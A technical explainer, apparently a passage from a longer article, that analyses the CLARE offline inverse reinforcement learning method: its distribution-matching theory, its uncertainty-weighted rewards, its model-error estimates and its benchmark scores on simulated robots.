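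A buffer that holds both batches in equal parts has average frequencies of 0.55, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15. The rewards become 0.17 for the stride, −0.17 for the shuffle and 0.29 for the recovery. The reward for the lunge stays at −1, even though the policy no longer lunges.

Because of the buffer, the loss compares the target with an average of past policies and reacts late to the current one. The recovery, for example, keeps a positive reward although the policy now performs it exactly as often as the expert, so the next policy update may make it too frequent. As the buffer grows, each old batch becomes a smaller part of the average. The exact solution for an unrecorded pair stays at −1 however small that part becomes, but the pair has less influence on a network's training. Yue and colleagues don't report a comparison without the buffer, so its effect on CLARE's scores is unknown.

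### The game as distribution matching

Yue and colleagues prove that the contest between reward and policy is equivalent to a problem with no reward in it. Their Theorem 4.1 states that

min over r, max over π of L(π,r) = max over ρ̂ of { α H̄(ρ̂) − Z_β D_ψ(ρ̂, t) }.

L(π,r) is the reward loss plus the policy's entropy bonus. On the right, ρ̂ ranges over every occupancy measure that some policy can produce in the learned model, H̄(ρ̂) is the entropy of that policy, and t is the target distribution from the closed-form reward. D_ψ measures how far apart ρ̂ and t are. The best policy therefore balances staying close to the target inside the model against keeping its entropy high.

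The proof adapts an argument by Ho and Ermon. It first collects the loss terms that are linear in the reward, which gives Z_β times the sum of (ρ̂ − t)r over all pairs. Each occupancy measure in the model belongs to exactly one policy, so the maximisation can run over occupancy measures instead of policies. The objective is then concave in the occupancy measure and convex in the reward, so swapping the minimisation and the maximisation does not change the answer.

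Once they have changed places, the reward can respond to each candidate occupancy measure. Its best response lowers the objective by

ψ*(t − ρ̂) = max over r of { Σ (t − ρ̂) r − ψ(r) },

multiplied by Z_β. The function ψ* is called the convex conjugate of ψ, and D_ψ(ρ̂, t) is defined as this quantity. The theorem requires each weight to be large enough that no target frequency is negative.

The regulariser determines the measure of distance. If ψ averages the squared reward over a fixed distribution m, substituting r = (t − p)/(2m) gives a distance of

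Σ (t − p)² / (4m).

For the rollouts in the table above, the distance is about 0.32, of which the lunge contributes 0.15. The policy can reduce the distance most by giving up the lunge. When m is the target, the distance is a quarter of the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

Other regularisers produce other distances. If ψ only restricts the reward to lie between −R and R, the best response is R on every pair the policy visits too rarely and −R on every pair it visits too often. The distance is then 2R times the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in frequency. Ho and Ermon chose a regulariser that produces the Jensen–Shannon divergence. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) presents both that case and the general form with a convex conjugate.

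The theorem describes the practical algorithm only approximately, because it treats the regulariser as a function of the reward alone. CLARE's mix contains rollouts, so the squared term also depends on the policy. Al-Hafez and colleagues identify the same problem in IQ-Learn and correct the policy's objective for it. In CLARE, with an equal mix and only current rollouts, this correction would make the policy maximise r + r²/2 instead of r, so a penalty of −1 would count as −0.5. CLARE's policy update omits the correction, so it penalises unrecorded pairs more than the full min-max problem would.

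### When the policy matches the target

If the policy matched the target exactly, t − p would be zero for every pair, and so would the reward given by the formula. CLARE does not reach this point because the buffer contains old rollouts, the target is difficult to match in a learned model, and training includes an entropy bonus.

Short rollouts make an exact match difficult because each one starts from a recorded state, so in five-step rollouts, one generated pair in five contains a recorded state. If half the recordings come from a controller acting at random, about a tenth of all generated pairs contain that controller's states, whatever the policy does. The expert may never have visited those states.

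Errors in the dynamics model can also make the target unreachable. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the expert's normal stride makes the robot drift to the left. In the model, a policy that copied the expert's actions would leave the expert's path, so the policy has to lean right to stay near it. Matching frequencies in the model can thus pull the policy away from the expert's actions. The real robot doesn't drift, so leaning right would take it off the expert's path.

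Even in a perfect model, the entropy bonus prevents an exact match, because it pushes the policy to act more randomly than the expert and some reward has to remain to keep the policy close to the expert.

A single decision between two actions shows how much remains. Suppose the expert takes a long step 90 per cent of the time and a short one 10 per cent, and nothing happens afterwards. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the squared reward have a fixed weight m of 0.5 on each action. If the policy takes the long step with probability q, the distance is (0.9 − q)², and the best policy maximises

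α H(q) − (0.9 − q)².

With an entropy weight α of 0.1, q is about 0.82 at the solution, and the reward is about 0.077 for the long step and −0.077 for the short one. With α at 0.01, q rises to about 0.89 and the rewards shrink to about ±0.01. With α at zero, the policy matches the expert exactly and both rewards are zero. The long step has the higher reward for any positive α, but the size of the rewards depends on the algorithm's entropy weight as well as on the expert.

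Without the squared penalty, the policy would match the expert exactly, as in the unregularised problem, but the rewards wouldn't vanish. At α = 0.1, the long step must score about 0.22 more than the short one for a policy that otherwise prefers randomness to choose it 90 per cent of the time. Ho and Ermon explain this as constrained optimisation, in which the learned costs (negative rewards) are the dual variables that enforce equality with the expert's frequencies. CLARE's squared penalty discourages large rewards, so the rewards are smaller but the policy matches the expert less closely.

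### Where CLARE adds caution

Ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, run in a learned model, also lowers the reward on model rollouts. Yue and colleagues mark their additions to the standard objective in blue: the weights β, the factor Z_β, the average over all recorded data, and the use of model rollouts in place of real experience. They don't mark the lowering of the reward as an addition. They write that when every weight is zero, the loss reduces to the ordinary method, "enabling the agent to explore the model without restrictions".

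That push doesn't depend on whether the model is reliable. It lowers the reward on an accurately predicted stride if the policy strides too often, and it fades on a badly predicted recovery if the policy recovers too rarely. In the table above, the recovery had the highest reward. If the model predicts recoveries poorly, that high reward steers the policy into the region where it can learn the wrong thing.

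The weights can prevent this by changing the target. Suppose the estimated model error is high for the recovery and low for the stride and the shuffle. A weight of −2 on the recovery cancels its expert push, because 0.30 − 2 × 0.15 = 0. Positive weights on the stride and the shuffle can divide the removed 0.30 between them. These weights are only illustrative; CLARE has a rule for choosing them from the estimated error.

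| State-action pair | Weight β | New target | Reward with zero weights | Reward with these weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Steady stride | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Shuffle | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.29 | −0.07 |
| Recovery from a stumble | −2.00 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| Lunge | none | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The expert's recovery falls from the highest reward to a negative one, while the shuffle, which no expert performed, loses most of its penalty. To be cautious, the method imitates the expert less where the dynamics model is unreliable and accepts more ordinary behaviour where the model is accurate.

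The weights β are defined only for recorded pairs, so they don't change the lunge's reward. They can't be used to distinguish an unrecorded action that the model predicts well from one it predicts badly. They can only change how attractive the recorded alternatives are.

Yue and colleagues tested the weights by training without them on 5,000 expert and 50,000 mediocre steps. They report that the unweighted version could not handle reward extrapolation error effectively and that the conservative reward made training more stable. Both versions lower the reward on rollouts, so the improvement in this comparison is attributable to the weights.

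## How much weight each recorded data point gets

Yue and colleagues derive CLARE's weights β(s,a) from an upper bound on the return gap, which is how much worse the learned policy performs than the expert in the real environment. They find the behaviour that minimises this bound, then set the weights so that the reward steers the policy toward that behaviour.

### A limit on the return gap

Suppose the true reward, which the algorithm never sees, lies between −1 and 1 for every state-action pair. Let J(π) be a policy's average reward under its occupancy measure in the real environment, so that J also lies between −1 and 1. Theorem 4.2 in the CLARE paper states that

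J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ C · E_rollouts[D_TV(T, T̂)] + 2 D_TV(ρ̂, ρ̃_E) + 2 D_TV(ρ̃_E, ρ_E),

where C = 2γ / (1 − γ). Here π_E is the expert's policy and ρ_E its true occupancy measure, ρ̃_E holds the frequencies in the expert recordings, and ρ̂ is the learned policy's occupancy measure in the dynamics model. The total variation distance D_TV is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

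The first term is the model's one-step prediction error, averaged over the pairs that the policy visits in its rollouts. If each prediction is off by ε in total variation, the distribution of states can be off by as much as hε after h steps. The discounted average of this bound over all future steps is εγ / (1 − γ). Rewards between −1 and 1 can at most double it, so the constant C is 2γ / (1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, C is 198, so an average error of 0.001 adds about 0.2 to the limit.

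The second term is the distance between the rollouts and the expert recordings. In the previous section's four-pair example, the total variation distance is 0.5, so this term adds 1.

The third term is the sampling error in the expert recordings. A short recording may by chance contain too many strides and too few recoveries. Policy training cannot reduce this term, but more expert data can.

Diverse data help through the first term. Under an additional statistical assumption, Yue and colleagues replace the model error at each pair with a quantity proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the pair occurs in all the recordings. Recording a movement four times as often halves this quantity. Recordings of the expert and the poor controller count equally here because both move the same robot under the same physics.

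The theorem holds for every reward between −1 and 1, so it doesn't require knowledge of the true reward. It must therefore cover the worst such reward, under which every departure from the expert's frequencies lowers the return as much as possible.

### When to give up expert behaviour

The first two terms conflict wherever the expert did something the model predicts badly, because copying the expert increases the first term and avoiding the behaviour increases the second.

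Let c(s,a) be C times the model's total variation error at the state-action pair (s,a), and let c_min be its lowest value. Moving a small frequency δ from pair i to the best-predicted pair reduces the first term by (c_i − c_min)δ. It increases the second term by 2δ, because one pair now falls short of the expert's frequency by δ and another exceeds it by δ. The move therefore lowers the sum of the two terms only if c_i is more than 2 above c_min. Both terms keep changing at the same rate as more frequency is moved, so if moving some of pair i's frequency lowers the sum, moving all of it lowers the sum the most.

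Theorem 4.3 gives the resulting target frequencies, and Corollary 4.1 gives the weights that produce them:

| Model error at the pair | Target frequency | Weight β |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (c = c_min) | Expert frequency + Δ | Δ / frequency in all recorded data |
| More than 2 above the lowest | 0 | −expert frequency / frequency in all recorded data |
| In between | Expert frequency | 0 |

Δ is the total frequency removed from the badly predicted pairs, divided by the number of pairs with the lowest error. The total added equals the total removed, so the target still sums to 1 and the factor Z_β in the loss equals 1.

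This rule gives the weights in the previous section's example if the recovery's model error is more than 2 above the lowest, which the stride and the shuffle share. It moves the recovery's frequency of 0.30 to the stride and the shuffle, 0.15 each. Dividing each change by the corresponding frequency in all the recordings gives weights of 0.15 / 0.35 = 0.43 for the stride, 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.30 for the shuffle and −0.30 / 0.15 = −2 for the recovery. These weights produce the target in the earlier table, where the recovery's reward falls from 0.80 to −0.40.

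A policy matching this target would differ from the expert recordings by 0.30 in total variation, which adds 0.6 to the limit. The rule allows this increase because avoiding the recovery reduces the model-error term by more than 0.6.

The shuffle's frequency rises as much as the stride's, although no expert shuffled. The limit depends only on how accurately the model predicts a movement and how far the frequencies are from the expert's. Extra strides and extra shuffles affect the limit equally, even if strides make the robot walk and shuffles barely move it.

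The rule also depends on relative error. If the model predicted every pair equally badly, no pair would be more than 2 above the lowest, so every weight would be zero. In that case, the policy could not reduce its exposure to model error by changing its behaviour.

The target in the proof is the best of all distributions over state-action pairs, including those that no policy can produce. A policy controls which states it visits only through its actions. If the robot sometimes stumbles while striding, its policy also visits the states that follow a stumble, so it may be unable to match a target with no recoveries. The policy whose distribution is closest to the target may not be the one with the smallest limit. The practical algorithm also measures closeness with a squared distance, whereas the theorem uses total variation.

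### The rule for continuous data

The formulas use the frequency of each pair. Exact pairs almost never repeat in continuous data, so Yue and colleagues count every recorded pair as occurring once. If there are D recorded pairs, D_E of them from the expert, each pair has a frequency of 1/D in all the data, and each expert pair has a frequency of 1/D_E in the expert data.

They also replace the comparison with the lowest error by a single threshold, the uncertainty bar u. Let N′ be the number of recorded points with estimated error at or below u, and N″ the number of expert points above it. The weights are

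- β = N″D / (N′D_E) for every point at or below the bar,
- β = −D / D_E for an expert point above the bar,
- β = 0 for a diverse point above the bar.

Suppose there are 100 expert points and 300 diverse points. The estimated error is above the threshold for 20 of the expert points, and at or below it for 250 of the 400 total points. The positive weight is 20 × 400 / (250 × 100) = 0.32, and the negative weight is −400 / 100 = −4.

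| Recorded points | Number | Weight β | Target per point | Group total | Label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Expert, at or below the bar | 80 | 0.32 | 0.0108 | 0.864 | 4.32 |
| Expert, above the bar | 20 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diverse, at or below the bar | 170 | 0.32 | 0.0008 | 0.136 | 0.32 |
| Diverse, above the bar | 130 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The group totals sum to 1. The 20 unreliable expert points lose their combined frequency of 0.20, and each of the 250 reliable points gains 0.0008.

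The last column uses the least-squares form of the reward update from the previous section, with an equal mix of recordings and rollouts. Without weights, every expert point has the label 4 and every diverse point has the label 0. The weight is added to the label, so an unreliable expert point ends up with the same label as a diverse point, which is still higher than the −1 of the model rollouts. The expert point's reward turns negative only if enough rollout samples lie close to it that the network's average of the two labels falls below zero.

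CLARE imitates diverse data only to replace expert behaviour that it has removed. If no expert point is above the bar, N″ and all the weights are zero, including the weights on the diverse data. CLARE then reduces to plain maximum-entropy learning, and its target contains none of the diverse controller's behaviour.

Yue and colleagues describe a low bar as more conservative because it keeps the policy closer to well-supported data, but a low bar can also move the policy away from the expert. Suppose the bar is so low that all 100 expert points are above it and 200 diverse points remain below. Those 200 points then each get a weight of 2 and a target frequency of 0.005, and the policy imitates only the diverse controller. The rule does not account for whether that controller was nearly as good as the expert or acted at random.

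The theoretical rule leaves expert points with intermediate errors at their original frequency, but the practical rule has no such middle group. It gives extra weight to an expert point whose error is just below the threshold and no weight to an almost identical point just above it.

### How the bar compares with the theory

The theoretical rule is very strict when γ is 0.99, which makes C 198. A pair gets no weight in the target if its model error exceeds the lowest by 2 / 198, or about 0.01 in total variation. For a single bell-shaped prediction with the correct spread, that is an error in the mean of only about 2.5 per cent of a standard deviation. With γ at 0.9, C would be 18 and the threshold about 0.11, so the strictness comes mostly from the long horizon.

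J lies between −1 and 1, so no policy can be more than 2 worse than the expert. When the average model error in the policy's rollouts reaches about 0.01, the first term of the limit alone equals 2, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

In continuous spaces, the limit is uninformative for any model of this kind. The robot simulators in the standard tests are deterministic, so each state and action leads to exactly one next state, but the model predicts a bell curve over next states. The total variation distance between a single point and a bell curve is always 1, however close the curve's centre is to the true next state. Every state-action pair would therefore have the same error, no pair's error would exceed the lowest by 2, and the theoretical rule would set every weight to zero.

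Yue and colleagues state that their theory covers finite state and action spaces, and they treat the recorded data as samples from a large finite space. Dividing the robot's postures into cells allows the distributions to overlap, but the errors then depend on the size of the cells. The theory supports raising the weights where the model is accurate and lowering them where it is not, but it doesn't determine how accurate the model must be for a weight to go up.

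The value of u is therefore a tuning choice. Yue and colleagues choose it separately for each task and dataset from 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, based on the scores of the resulting policies. They scale the estimated errors to lie between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.6 does not correspond to a fixed amount of model error, and it can remove very different shares of the expert data in two tasks.

How many points a given threshold removes depends on the distribution of the estimates. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, measured how much several learned models disagreed about recorded pairs. In most datasets, disagreement was low on most pairs and very high on a few. If the highest estimate is 50 times the average, dividing every estimate by the highest puts the average at 0.02, so even a threshold of 0.4 removes only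 extreme cases.

Ni and colleagues also report that disagreement is low on frequently visited pairs and high on rare ones. If CLARE's estimate behaves the same way, the rule will tend to remove the expert's rarest actions. For example, an expert at walking rarely stumbles, so its recoveries from stumbles would be among the actions the rule is most likely to remove.

### What the error estimate measures

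The true model error is unknown, so CLARE uses an estimate from an earlier method, MOPO. Yue and colleagues train seven neural networks on the recorded transitions and keep the five that predict held-out data best. Each network predicts a bell curve for the next state, with a mean μ_i and a covariance matrix Σ_i that describes its spread. The estimated error at a pair is the largest spread that any network predicts,

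c(s,a) = max over i of ‖Σ_i(s,a)‖_F,

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries.

A network can predict a small spread and still be wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) separates two kinds of uncertainty. Each network's predicted variance represents irreducible randomness in the environment, while disagreement between the networks' predictions represents a lack of knowledge that more data can reduce. CLARE's estimate uses only the first kind. If five networks each predict a narrow distribution but center it in a different place, the estimate is low even though at least four of them must be wrong.

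The estimate can still be informative in a deterministic simulator. There is no true randomness for the variance to represent, so a network trained by maximum likelihood predicts a larger variance where its predictions differ more from the recorded next states. For example, a foot striking the ground is hard to predict because a tiny difference in height changes when it makes contact. But the recorded errors constrain the predicted variance only near the data.

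CLARE partly avoids this problem because it needs estimates only at recorded points. But the policy will visit postures near a recorded point, not the exact point. A network can closely fit one unusual recovery and predict a narrow curve there, yet be wrong about a recovery that starts with slightly more lean.

### Tests of the estimate

In *COMBO*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tested the same estimate on two tasks that require new behaviour. The data were recorded from robots trained to run fast, but in the new tasks one robot had to jump as high as possible and the other had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. They scaled the estimated and true model errors to between 0 and 1 and fitted a straight line to predict the true error from the estimate. The predictions were inaccurate on both tasks. They used this result to argue for their own method, which doesn't estimate model error.

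A straight-line fit is a stricter test than CLARE needs. The weights depend only on which side of the threshold a point falls, so the estimate has to rank points correctly but doesn't have to be proportional to the error. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) measured both properties on two simulated robots in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They first trained models on one dataset and tested them on recordings from other policies. They then trained policies to exploit the models and replayed the resulting rollouts in the true simulator to find the errors.

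| Test | Robot | Rank correlation, CLARE's estimate | Linear correlation, CLARE's estimate | Rank correlation, ensemble standard deviation |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Other policies' recordings | HalfCheetah | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Other policies' recordings | Hopper | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Exploiting rollouts | HalfCheetah | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Exploiting rollouts | Hopper | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

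The estimate ranked errors much better than it predicted their size, which is consistent with the poor straight-line fit in the COMBO paper. The ensemble standard deviation, which combines the predicted spread with the disagreement between networks, ranked errors somewhat better than the estimate did in every test.

Lu and colleagues also tested the estimates as detectors, which is closer to how CLARE uses its threshold. A prediction from the tenth with the largest errors received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen other prediction about 89 per cent of the time. The figure was only 76 per cent for the tenth of points farthest from the recorded data. This difference suits CLARE, because its theory concerns model error rather than distance from the data. But averaged over possible thresholds, only about half of the flagged predictions were among the tenth with the largest errors.

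The same study found two problems with choosing u. Large values of CLARE's estimate cluster near the top of its range, so a small change in u can reclassify many points. The estimate also takes the maximum over the networks, so adding networks tends to raise it and changes the shape of its distribution. A value of u tuned for five networks may therefore not suit ten.

Later methods produce better uncertainty estimates. *SUMO* (2024) estimates the uncertainty of a generated transition by searching for comparable ones in the recorded data. Replacing MOPO's estimate with this one raised MOPO's average benchmark score from 59.7 to 69.3. MOPO subtracts its estimate from the reward on model rollouts, so the gain doesn't show how much CLARE would benefit from the same change.

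Researchers still use the older kind of estimate. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the largest predicted standard deviation in an ensemble, and notes that this estimate may not match the true dynamics away from the data. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) says that error away from the data is typically highly correlated with uncertainty from lack of knowledge, but that inaccurate estimates often reduce performance.

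In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) examined the robotic world model that separates the two kinds of uncertainty. On recordings of a four-legged robot, disagreement between the model's five predictors ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100-step rollouts, but badly understated their size. Even one step ahead, the average error was 8.3 times the disagreement, compared with about 0.8 times for a well-calibrated estimate. The five predictors share most of their parameters, which limits how much they can disagree. Ensembles of independently trained networks came closer to the true error but still understated it.

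Singh's result for the predicted spread, the quantity that CLARE uses, was much worse. For predictions one step ahead, the spread was 1,827 times smaller than the error. The cause was the training loss, which squares the distance between the true next state and a random draw from the predicted bell curve. The expected loss is (μ − y)² + σ², where μ is the predicted mean, y the true value and σ the predicted spread, so training drives the spread toward zero. CLARE trains its networks by maximum likelihood, which penalises a spread that is too narrow. When Singh trained the same kind of network by maximum likelihood on artificial data with known noise, it recovered the noise level almost exactly. The failure therefore doesn't apply to CLARE as published, but a small change to the loss in a reimplementation could make CLARE's weights meaningless.

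Singh trained no policies and used a small dataset from one robot with one gait. The earlier tests evaluated the estimates on data that the models had not seen, but CLARE applies its estimate mostly to its own training data. Singh compared training and held-out data and, for one-step predictions, found no clear difference in how far disagreement understated the error. No one has tested whether this holds for CLARE's estimate.

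Scaling the estimates and tuning u can compensate for estimates that are too large or too small, but not for estimates that put the points in the wrong order. Suppose that, in the example with 100 expert points, 10 of the 20 points above the bar are actually well predicted, and 10 badly predicted points are below it. The expert labels of the 10 well-predicted points fall from 4 to 0. Those of the 10 badly predicted points rise from 4 to 4.32, so the reward update pushes the policy toward them harder than it would without weights.

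## The training loop and the measured results

CLARE alternates between training a policy on model rollouts and adjusting the reward. The algorithm that Yue and colleagues published runs in this order:

1. Train seven networks on all the recordings to predict the next state, and keep the five that predict held-out data best.
2. Estimate the model error at every recorded pair and compute the weights β(s,a), which then stay fixed.
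3. Start with an untrained policy and an untrained reward network.
4. Train the policy for 500 epochs with the reward held fixed. In each epoch, start 5,000 rollouts from recorded states, run each for five steps, and make 20 gradient updates to the policy and its value estimates.
5. Add the rollouts to the replay buffer and make five gradient updates to the reward network.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until training converges.

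Policy training uses soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. At each step of a rollout, the program picks one of the five networks at random to predict the next state. An action that scores well because of an error in a single network therefore benefits from that error only about one time in five.

Each round updates the policy 10,000 times and the reward five times. Yue and colleagues report that training converges in about five to ten rounds, within an hour on one workstation. The reward network therefore receives only 25 to 50 updates, which is very few for a four-layer network, so the finished reward is probably far from the minimum of the loss and may still depend on its random starting values.

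### Choices that keep training stable

Five-step rollouts limit how far prediction errors can compound, but they also produce the unreliable value estimates that Sims and colleagues found at the end of short rollouts. Yue and colleagues report no comparison with other lengths, so the argument for five steps depends on other research into rollout error.

The reward also changes slowly. Its step size is 5 × 10⁻⁵, a sixth of the policy's and a twentieth of the dynamics model's. Yue and colleagues found that a small step size made training more stable. The reward update compares the expert with the current policy, and this comparison is most informative when the policy is close to the best one for the current reward. If the reward changes too fast, the policy is always adapting to an outdated version of it.

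Zeng and colleagues prove a version of this in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* for their own algorithm, Offline ML-IRL, which alternates in a similar way but has no weights. If training runs for K rounds with a reward step size proportional to 1/√K, the average gap between the policy and the best policy for the current reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, down to a floor set by errors in the value estimates. This rate guarantees little after five or ten rounds, but CLARE updates the policy 10,000 times per round, which gives it much more time to adapt to the current reward.

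CLARE also pulls the policy towards recorded actions. Yue and colleagues add the term

−λ E_D′[log π(a|s)]

to the loss that the policy minimises, where D′ is a subset of the recordings and λ is 0.25. The term falls when the policy gives recorded actions a higher probability, so it amounts to behavioural cloning alongside the learned reward. They say that it "lacks theoretical guarantees" but speeds up training.

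This term makes the results harder to interpret, because a policy may do well by copying recorded actions rather than by following the reward. In the first round, the reward network is untrained, so only this term guides the policy toward actions in the recordings. Yue and colleagues report no run with λ set to zero. They also don't say whether D′ contains expert actions, diverse actions or both.

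### Scores on four simulated robots

Yue and colleagues tested CLARE on D4RL, a public collection of recordings from simulated robots. Besides Walker2d, they used the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged runner Half-Cheetah and the four-legged Ant. Each dataset contained 10,000 state-action pairs. In some datasets all the pairs came from an expert, and in others half came from an expert and half from a medium-skill or random controller.

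The experiments compared CLARE with five other methods. Four were behavioural cloning, the offline imitation methods EDM and AVRIL, and IQ-Learn, which learns a value function that implies both a reward and a policy. The fifth was MOMAX, which trains the policy with COMBO inside ordinary maximum-entropy learning. The table gives average scores over seven random seeds. The data score is the score of the medium or random recordings for mixed datasets, and of the expert recordings for the others.

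| Recordings | Robot | Data score | CLARE | IQ-Learn | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Expert and random | Walker2d | 2 | 2,874 | 257 | 18 |
| | Hopper | 18 | 1,892 | 524 | 110 |
| | Ant | −64 | 1,960 | −247 | −428 |
| | Half-Cheetah | −505 | 1,114 | 124 | −87 |
| Expert and medium | Walker2d | 3,496 | 3,613 | 1,677 | 1,674 |
| | Hopper | 1,423 | 2,135 | 2,050 | 947 |
| | Ant | 3,969 | 3,879 | 222 | 2,146 |
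| | Half-Cheetah | 4,668 | 4,889 | 2,958 | 2,375 |
| Expert only | Walker2d | 5,010 | 4,991 | 2,445 | 1,666 |
| | Hopper | 3,603 | 2,605 | 2,854 | 1,436 |
| | Ant | 5,173 | 3,940 | 375 | 1,798 |
| | Half-Cheetah | 10,749 | 4,975 | 3,751 | 242 |

CLARE has the highest score in 11 of the 12 settings, and IQ-Learn leads in the other, Hopper with expert data alone. Yue and colleagues give standard deviations only as ranges across the four robots: 156 to 281 with random data, 16 to 128 with medium data and 42 to 90 with expert data alone. Most of CLARE's leads are much larger than these deviations, but its 85-point lead over IQ-Learn on Hopper with medium data may not be.

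The competing methods did so badly that these leads are hard to interpret. On Ant, EDM scored about −3,000 and AVRIL about 1,000 whichever dataset they trained on, which suggests that neither learned much from the recordings. Behavioural cloning scored 242 on Half-Cheetah with 10,000 expert pairs, and ten times as much when medium data replaced half of them.

Cloning did much better in tests by Zeng and colleagues than in the original tests. With 10,000 expert steps, it scored 4,936 on Half-Cheetah, where Yue and colleagues report 4,975 for CLARE, and 3,237 on Hopper, where they report 2,605. On Walker2d it scored only 2,823, compared with CLARE's 4,991. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different expert recordings and the cloning scores on Half-Cheetah had a standard deviation of 2,836. Still, it suggests that much of CLARE's lead over cloning in the original tests came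 from a weak cloning baseline.

When half the data came from the medium controller, CLARE scored within 5 per cent of that controller on Walker2d, Ant and Half-Cheetah. A policy that reproduced the medium controller would have done about as well on these tasks. CLARE clearly improved on the controller only on Hopper, where it scored half again as much.

Yue and colleagues also varied the amount of expert data while keeping 50,000 medium pairs in the dataset, this time with five seeds.

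| Robot | 2,000 expert pairs | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Half-Cheetah | 4,754 | 4,978 | 5,207 | 7,866 | 10,930 | 11,122 |
| Hopper | 1,990 | 2,273 | 2,508 | 2,992 | 3,571 | 3,566 |
| Walker2d | 3,440 | 3,632 | 4,753 | 4,982 | 4,978 | 4,991 |
| Ant | 3,375 | 3,867 | 3,969 | 4,386 | 4,798 | 4,911 |

On Half-Cheetah, CLARE's score stays close to the medium controller's 4,668 until there are more than 10,000 expert pairs. With 50,000, it passes the expert recordings' score of 10,749. CLARE can therefore reach expert performance on this robot, but only with far more expert data than the main tests provided. Yue and colleagues conclude that the number of expert samples matters most once the recordings cover the expert's behaviour reasonably well.

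### Medium recordings help more than random ones

Yue and colleagues started with 5,000 expert pairs and measured how much another 5,000 pairs improved the score. Medium data raised Half-Cheetah's score from 1,714 to 4,889 and Ant's from 1,978 to 3,879. An extra 5,000 expert pairs raised them to 4,975 and 3,940, so the medium data were almost as useful on these two robots. The gains were smaller on Walker2d, from 2,858 to 3,613, and on Hopper, from 1,886 to 2,135.

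Random data lowered the Half-Cheetah score by about a third, to 1,114, and changed the Hopper and Ant scores by less than 1 per cent. The Walker2d score rose by either 16 or 116 points, because Yue and colleagues report 2,874 for the same dataset in one table and 2,974 in another.

The benefit of medium data also depends on how much expert data there is. With 10,000 expert pairs, adding 50,000 medium pairs changed every robot's score by less than 5 per cent, and the scores for Hopper and Walker2d fell slightly.

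Better coverage for the dynamics model could explain part of the difference in results between medium and random data. A random controller soon falls, so its recordings mostly improve the model in postures that a good walker never reaches. Medium recordings cover postures closer to the expert's, but they also contain good actions to copy, which could explain the difference too. Yue and colleagues give both explanations, and their experiments cannot separate them. A test could do so by using the medium recordings to fit the dynamics model but excluding them from the weights and the extra pull towards recorded actions.

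### Choosing the uncertainty bar

Yue and colleagues report in their appendix that lowering the uncertainty bar u from 0.8 to 0.6 raised the score in all 12 settings. Lowering it again to 0.4 raised the score in 3 settings and reduced it in the other 9. These scores only partly support their statement, based on a test with 10,000 expert pairs, that performance improves as u falls.

| Recordings and robot | u = 0.4 | u = 0.6 | u = 0.8 |
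|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expert and random, Walker2d | 2,897 | 2,990 | 1,083 |
| Expert and random, Half-Cheetah | 453 | 1,119 | 849 |
| Expert and medium, Half-Cheetah | 4,955 | 4,350 | 4,000 |
| Expert only, Ant | 2,747 | 3,926 | 3,330 |

The Half-Cheetah results are consistent with a low threshold shifting weight from expert points to points the model predicts better, regardless of which controller recorded them. This does little harm when the non-expert half of the data comes from a medium controller. When that half comes from a random controller, the policy imitates random movement, and the score at a threshold of 0.4 is less than half the score at 0.6. Ant doesn't follow this pattern, since it did best at 0.4 with random data.

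Yue and colleagues chose u by the highest true score, but an offline user cannot do this because measuring that score requires the true reward and access to the robot. The choice sometimes matters a great deal. On Walker2d with random data, using 0.8 instead of 0.6 would lower the score by almost two-thirds.

Tuning u raised CLARE's reported scores above what an offline user should expect, but it did not create CLARE's lead over the other methods. Even with the worst of the three values of u in every case, CLARE would still have come first in 10 of the 12 settings, losing only to IQ-Learn on Hopper with medium data and with expert data alone.

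### Removing the weights and reusing the reward

In their test on 5,000 expert and 50,000 medium pairs, Yue and colleagues attribute the weighted version's advantage to how it handles reward extrapolation error. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the weights also change what the policy imitates. The unweighted version imitates only the expert pairs, and adding the weights moves some of the target to medium behaviour, which is easier to reproduce because the recordings contain ten times as much of it. A useful control would move the same amount of weight to randomly chosen recorded points. If it did equally well, the estimates of model error would not be responsible for the gain.

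Another experiment tested the learned reward separately from the policy. Yue and colleagues used soft actor-critic to train a new policy in the real environment (the robot simulator), replacing the true reward with one that CLARE had learned. They report that the learned reward was "highly instructive for online learning" and that training was more stable than with the true reward.

This result is stronger evidence about the reward than CLARE's own scores. The new policy trains on correct dynamics and explores for itself, so it can reach postures that appeared in neither the recordings nor CLARE's rollouts. If the reward had been high for falling or an odd posture, the new policy could have found and exploited it. But the robot and its physics were the same as in the recordings, so the experiment doesn't show that the reward would work for a heavier robot or on different ground.

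Yue and colleagues attribute the extra stability to the conservative reward's penalty on risky behaviour. Another possibility is that a reward for resembling the expert's movements gives more guidance at each step than a reward for speed. Comparing CLARE's reward with one learned without the weights would help distinguish these explanations.

### CLARE as a baseline in later papers

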